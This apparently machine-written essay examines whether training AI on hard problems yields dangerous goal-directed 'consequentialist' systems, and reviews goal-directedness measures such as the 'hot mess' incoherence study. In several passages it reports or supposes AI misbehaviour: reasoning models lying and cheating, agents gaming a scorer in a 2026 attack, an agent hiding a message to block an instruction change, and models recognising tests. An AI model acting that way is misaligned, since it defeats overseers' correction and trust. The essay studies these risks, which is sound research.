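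### Searching by imitation

The second step of the consequentialism argument is that training an AI on hard problems produces search, whether or not anyone designs it in. If this means that rewarding right answers creates search from nothing, Yue and colleagues' results count against it. So does the fact that the small Llama model hardly developed habits such as backtracking until researchers showed it examples. These results are compatible with a weaker version, in which pretraining supplies some search and the reward makes it more common. The curriculum paper's position, if correct, would support a version in between, in which reinforcement learning builds on habits the model learned by imitation until it can do things it couldn't do before.

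Imitation and search are also compatible. Human writing contains many examples of people searching, such as when they work through a proof or look for a bug. A chess pupil might copy a teacher's habit of checking every move for threats before playing it, but the pupil is still searching when using that habit in a new game.

Choosing better among known routes can be search too, since search includes deciding which steps to keep and which to drop. In Yue and colleagues' test, the base model gets credit if any of its 256 attempts is right, but only because the tester has the answers and can pick out a correct attempt. The model has no such help in ordinary use. After training, it more often gets the right answer on its first try, so it depends less on that help. It might do this by judging its steps better, or by starting on a good route out of habit. Pass@k counts only final answers, so it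 can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

On long tasks, reliability may determine whether a model can do the work. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of the time. An agent that changes a company's live database can't make 256 attempts and keep the best one. By improving reliability, reinforcement learning could therefore produce the persistence and ability to do long tasks that Soares described without adding any new kind of reasoning.

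The o1 flag episode is weaker evidence about the origin of search because o1-preview may have learned from human text how to restart a failed server. Reinforcement learning may have made it more likely than GPT-4o to use that procedure, which would fit the weaker version of step 2.

### Why the source of ability matters for danger

Byrnes cares where ability comes from mainly because he thinks imitation brings human restraint along with human skill. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he writes that reinforcement learning and planning algorithms turn harmless-sounding goals into ruthless ones. A reward for making someone happy could lead an AI to drug them, and a penalty for lying could teach it not to get caught, because the penalty applies only to detected lies. He appeals to what people saw when they built such systems before language models, including a program that paused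 Tetris forever to avoid losing.

Byrnes thinks reasoning models have moved some way from imitation toward consequentialism. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that would last, niceness that would turn to betrayal given a good opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent or grumpy. Training on human preferences removes most of the third kind, but it can't distinguish the first two because they look the same. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems then selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery.

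His evidence is the general argument, along with heavy users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He presents the proportions in an oversimplified diagram, not as measurements. He also blames some of the cheating on faulty training environments that companies can fix, and does not know whether companies could make models more competent without making them less trustworthy. OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced searches for hidden files before the July 2026 attack fits his account, but does not show that the agents were only pretending to be nice beforehand.

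Abram Demski, a safety researcher associated with MIRI, had already made a similar argument about o1 in *o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024). He thought that language models had imported human concepts well enough to be useful. For example, GPT-4 does not count exterminating all life as a successful plan to eliminate cancer. Demski admitted that he would have expected it to be harder to build a system that understood and cared about requests as well as GPT-4 did. But he thought these concepts would not withstand strong optimisation. He argued that o1 brings developers closer to having to specify human values exactly, because it "doubles down" on reinforcement learning. He also worried that rewarding whatever improves the answer could teach a model to reason in a language that people cannot read.

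One commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* thought that much of what researchers had learned about aligning language models would still apply. Developers can steer these models by choosing their data and giving them far more frequent feedback than evolution gave humans. The commenter expected this to keep an AI's goals local to its task, with some instrumental convergence but not enough to make it seize power. An AI that received feedback only after a year or more of work would take so long to train that it would lose out to others.

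Someone on Demski's side replied that feedback could be sparse without being that sparse. A chess program learns from wins and losses, and o1 was moving towards that kind of training. For example, developers might reward a model only for a complete formal proof or for winning a text-based game. The commenter pointed out that superhuman chess programs do not seek power in the real world. The reply was that chess is a closed world, while language models deal with the real one, so similar skill could be much more worrying in a language model.

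R1-Zero's training supports Demski's view of where training is heading, because the model received a single reward for each long chain of reasoning. But companies can also make feedback denser, as OpenAI does with new graders that assess how an agent did its work as well as whether it succeeded. These graders also give the model something else to fool, which Byrnes would regard as the same problem again.

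### Would human restraint survive?

Byrnes thinks imitation cannot take an AI all the way to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made since 30,000 BC, they would have to invent whole fields and decide which new ideas to keep. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that only consequentialism can select ideas reliably for so long, and that the models would gradually lose whatever niceness they had learned from human text. He believes today's kind of language model could not do this at all, and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI.

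One commenter asked why an AI could not learn by imitation the process people use to invent things. Human inventors are consequentialists to some extent, but most are not ruthless. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but not how the person changes during that month. This is a prediction about how imitation generalises, and he supports it with analogies instead of an experiment.

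Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep such AIs nice by continuing to train the AIs' character as they learned. Byrnes replied that character training relies on human text. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, training a model to say it will be honest would produce a liar. As a model moves further from its original training, there is less reason to expect its promises to mean what they do in human writing. This is a good reason to doubt that present methods will keep working, but it doesn't show how far a model can move before those methods fail.

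### Preferences about more than the distant future

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks a superintelligence could have both consequentialist preferences and other kinds. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls a preference consequentialist if it is about the state of the world after a course of action ends, especially long after. Other preferences can be about anything, including what happens along the way. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to expect a superintelligence to have only consequentialist preferences.

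A commenter objected that none of the pages Byrnes linked to showed Yudkowsky claiming this. The commenter said nobody thinks rational agents care only about the distant future, since people spend money on theme parks even though money is useful for almost any goal. Byrnes added a note to his post saying he might have misread Yudkowsky.

Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about what counts as a consequentialist preference. An AI that wants Byrnes to have power eventually might lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it to him later. An AI that wants him to keep power continuously would presumably accept his corrections. Byrnes does not really count the second AI's preference as consequentialist, because it isn't only about the distant future. The commenter does, because the AI still chooses its actions for their consequences.

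The commenter is right by Arbital's definition, since a preferred outcome can be something that holds from now on. But by that definition, an AI that keeps people in charge is also a consequentialist, so proving that hard problems require consequentialism would not prove that capable AIs will treat people as obstacles. Byrnes's narrower meaning is more closely tied to danger, but it is harder to establish from a reasoning model's success, because a model can solve a mathematics problem without any preference about the distant future.

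The commenter had another reason to doubt that preferences unrelated to consequences would last. An AI that merely refuses to commit murder itself might build a successor that doesn't refuse, much as someone disgusted by insects might happily let another person pick them up. An AI that wants more people to live would build a successor that wants the same. Both agreed that a preference for keeping someone in power continuously could also pass to a successor. But Byrnes offered it only as a toy example, and its ability to last does not show that training would produce it.

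## Measures of goal-directedness that a capable system could fail

Byrnes and his commenter disagreed about whether the same AI was a consequentialist because both used verbal definitions, from which nobody can calculate an answer. A mathematical definition would answer the objection that "consequentialist" is defined too loosely, if a capable system could score low on it. Two groups of researchers have each proposed a mathematical definition. Both start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may describe something as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

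### Goal or mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. A *device* description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to predict either way.

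The method starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) ÷ (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, and M(device) is the same for the device descriptions.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. It makes ten runs, five with the cheese on each side, and gets the cheese every time. The agent description has one unknown, how often the mouse makes a mistake. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, it gives the ten actions a probability of 1/11. The device description has two unknowns, the chance of going left when the cheese is on the left and the chance when it is on the right. It gives each group of five runs a probability of 1/6, or 1/36 for all ten. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) ÷ (1/11 + 1/36), or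 77%.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method strongly favored the device description. When it went straight to a balloon, the method favored the agent description by about 940 to 1. The method also favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so a system can act inefficiently and still count as an agent.

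In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description was far better than the agent description unless agents were allowed to switch goals along the path, in which case the agent description was far better. A language model may change its goal with each prompt, so whether it counts as an agent can likewise depend on whether the tester allows switches.

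The measure doesn't depend on how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without tree search. They consider it natural to describe the network as wanting to win, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. A high score therefore can't support the first step of the consequentialism argument, that hard problems require search.

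### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead of with a rule. For a single choice, their score is

score = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

where p(action) is the probability that the goal predicts for the action the system took:

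p(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

The number β measures how consistently the system chooses better options. When β is zero, the system chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always chooses the best option.

In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility −1. The best β is ln 2, because it predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative and its behaviour is just as predictable.

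Both measures depend on which goals the tester considers. The table applies both formulas to ten runs, again with the cheese on each side five times.

| What the mouse does | Goals considered | Probability that it is an agent | Score per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | Cheese | 77% | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese in four runs out of five on each side | Cheese | 65% | 0.19 |
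| Always goes left | Cheese | 1% | 0 |
| Always goes left | Cheese, or being on the left | 62% | 0.69 |

The mouse behaves the same way in the last two rows. It looks aimless until the tester considers that it might want to be on the left. If the tester allows goals about the actions themselves, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, and the looseness objection applies again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the tester score only goals about chosen outcomes.

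They also point out that an agent that takes instructions can get its full score only if the measure considers goals that depend on the instruction. This gives a way to distinguish goals set by the prompt from persistent ones. Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example asks equally often for more sales and for fewer, and the agent sets either a low price or a high one each time.

| Agent | Score for goals about sales alone | Score for goals about sales and the instruction |
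|---|---|---|
| Always does as the owner asks | 0 | 0.69 |
| Does as the owner asks 80% of the time | 0 | 0.19 |
| Raises sales whatever the owner asks | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The obedient agent runs the shop perfectly but scores zero in the first column, so a fully capable system fails the test for a persistent goal about sales. The critics said the argument's defenders had never allowed for this kind of result. To test for a persistent goal of earning good marks from the owner, the tester would have to add marks to the list of outcomes.

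So far the measure works only on a very small scale. MacDermott and colleagues tried it in a 4-by-10 grid, where the score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it. A tester must be able to run different strategies in the same environment to calculate a score, and the calculation may be impractical for complicated systems.

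### Whether models use the abilities they have

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't care or because it can't smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures for ignoring this difference, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, which Everitt himself had helped to write. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

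goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model's separately tested skills would let it average 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A less skilled model that also averages 16 cm scores 1 if that is the highest average its skills allow.

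Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In one task they built the tallest tower they could. In others they made two towers as equal as possible, sometimes while the program randomly changed their moves or inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The researchers tested each skill the tasks required separately, then simulated how well a model would do if it used all of them fully.

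No model clearly reached a full score on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build.

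This supports the LessWrong commenter who argued, against Yudkowsky, that the ability to assess and predict is different from a reluctance to give up. In these tests, a model's performance revealed little about how fully it used its abilities. The measure also separates ability from effort, which METR's time horizons do not. However, the tests date from spring 2025, and the researchers report no scores for reasoning models, which often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them. The tests therefore don't show whether reinforcement learning on hard problems makes models use their abilities more fully, as Yudkowsky's account of o1 implies.

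The results also give Soares's claim some support. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in most cases on a further test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed. So a model seems to have a fairly stable level of effort that a prompt only partly changes. Stable effort is different from a stable goal, though, and Everitt and colleagues say they tested only the goal in the prompt. They add that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish on time, which would conflict with careful measuring.

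A later benchmark, *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tests persistence more directly. It asked agents to collect a stated number of valid items and checked whether they continued until they had enough. Agents could take many sensible steps and still submit duplicates or claim to have finished too early. In one set of tasks, agents run by standard software completed nothing, but software that kept a list of the remaining work raised success to 25–50%. The improvement came from the software around the model, which fits the critics' view that the model and software together can be persistent without the model having a long-term goal.

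### Whether errors point in one direction

If a capable AI has the wrong goal, one might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which is consistent error such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which is error that changes from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error, so it is 0 if a model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors follow no pattern.

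The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software problems from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected, whereas one would expect a model with a stable goal of staying on to answer more consistently.

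Long reasoning might be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. They found more incoherence in the longer ones, although accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, which is that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. This would be a property of the questions rather than the models. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning does not always make errors less consistent.

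Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a minimum. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

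Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the fourth step of the consequentialism argument is less likely to hold. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure describes how a model's errors are divided between bias and variance, not how many it makes. A model with very low variance and even lower bias would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed.

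In software tasks, if a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Error-incoherence for that test is therefore p, so it can rise even when a model becomes much more reliable. A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 90% fails an eighth as often, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Over many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread, so this doesn't explain away the result about longer attempts.

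Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had put forward the "hot mess" theory that smarter entities tend to be less coherent in a blog post (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). Replying to RobertM, he defended the new measure. He thought RobertM's imaginary model would be much better to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies, making it harder for them to work together. But an agent that steals passwords in one run and money in another could pursue each aim tenaciously, and under the measure it would still count as incoherent. Another author accepted that the word had caused confusion and that the team had not studied whether errors are consistent within a single attempt. The team also revised its own blog post, parts of which Sohl-Dickstein agreed were sloppy.

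A commenter on RobertM's post gave the best reason to think the measure is relevant. Proponents expect an AI's capabilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such an AI would know how to get what it wanted and would have little reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. If failures vary from run to run, that is some evidence against the proponents' view. Someone else replied that randomness is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

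The evidence is weak mainly because of the tasks. A model that gives different wrong answers to a physics question has probably just made mistakes, which are little evidence of what it would do with access to a company's servers. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks rewarded the right thing, and they expect consistent errors to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be such a case, since nearly all the agents investigators examined were targeting the scorer, although the agents had influenced one another.

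### Goals from one prompt to the next

Persistent goals are the hardest to measure, and recent work has measured them indirectly. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examined a model's internal states while it wrote code for a series of sub-goals. The pattern for a given sub-goal gradually faded but remained recognisable while the model carried it out. It was also similar when the model had worked on different sub-goals beforehand or was using another programming language. Because the sub-goals were parts of an assigned task, the result shows that a model can represent a goal stably, but it doesn't show that the model has goals of its own.

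*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) used a version of Twenty Questions in which the model chooses the object. It describes how a model can answer every question truthfully and still drift from one object to another that fits the same answers. A model that loses track of its own choice within a conversation seems unlikely to keep a secret goal for months. But the model has little reason to hold on to its choice in a guessing game, and training may have given it much more stable goals.

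Neither of these experiments tracks a goal across unrelated prompts, as a test of Christiano's objection would need to. The table shows what researchers could learn by applying the main measures to reasoning models.

| Measure | Sense of consequentialism | Result that would favour proponents | Result that would favour critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Competence if goals may switch; a persistent goal if they may not | One goal predicts a model's actions under many unrelated prompts | A goal predicts well only if it may change with each prompt |
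| MacDermott and colleagues | Competence if goals may depend on the instruction; a persistent goal if they may not | A high score for some outcome that no instruction mentions | Scores near zero for every such outcome |
| Everitt and colleagues | Tenacity on an assigned task | Scores rise towards 1 as reasoning training makes models more able | Very able reasoning models with low scores |
| Hägele and colleagues | A persistent goal, indirectly | Errors become more consistent as tasks get harder | Errors become less consistent |

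None of them directly measures whether a model defends its goal against correction, but a tester could adapt the second one by letting the shop's agent either pass on or hide a message that its instructions will change. The tester could then treat whether the change takes effect like any other outcome, and an agent that always hid the message would get the maximum score for preventing the change.

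Neither side appears to have accepted any of these measures as a test, and Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI do not seem to have responded to Hägele and colleagues. One defender of the argument, commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, wrote that it doesn't matter much whether present models become more coherent as they grow, because an AI able to do the work of "a country of geniuses" would have to pursue long and complex goals coherently, however it was built. An earlier commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was planning for AIs that were about as much of a hot mess as humans, at least at first.

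Both positions are consistent, but a proponent who takes the first cannot also cite o1's tenacity as confirmation.

### Goals that have had no chance to show

A proponent can also reply that a model may have a goal it has never been able to act on. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues would miss such a goal, because it always gives a system zero for an outcome the system cannot affect. An agent with no access to the owner's bank account will score zero for wanting the money, whatever it would do with the password. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal, so the system may still have one.

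Rare opportunities cause a similar problem. If an agent would take the money in only one situation in a thousand, a tester who tried 200 random situations would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers could create the opportunity on purpose, but a capable model might recognise the test.

A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through certain earlier conditions, it must be at least as goal-directed towards those conditions as towards the outcome. A tester who suspects an agent of having a plan for next year can therefore look for signs of it this week. This does not help if the agent plans to behave well this week. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong goals may be helpful because helpfulness serves those goals, so good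 behaviour is an increasingly weak signal as AI becomes more capable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers may eventually be able to find goals by examining the network itself, though in 2024 they considered this research to be at an early stage.

Proponents could make the reply testable by saying in advance which opportunity would reveal the goal. For example, they might predict that a certain model, given a bank password and good reason to believe that nobody is watching, will move money in at least a tenth of its runs. If the model never moved money in 50 runs, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, because a model that moves money a tenth of the time would go 50 runs without doing so only about once in 200 tries.
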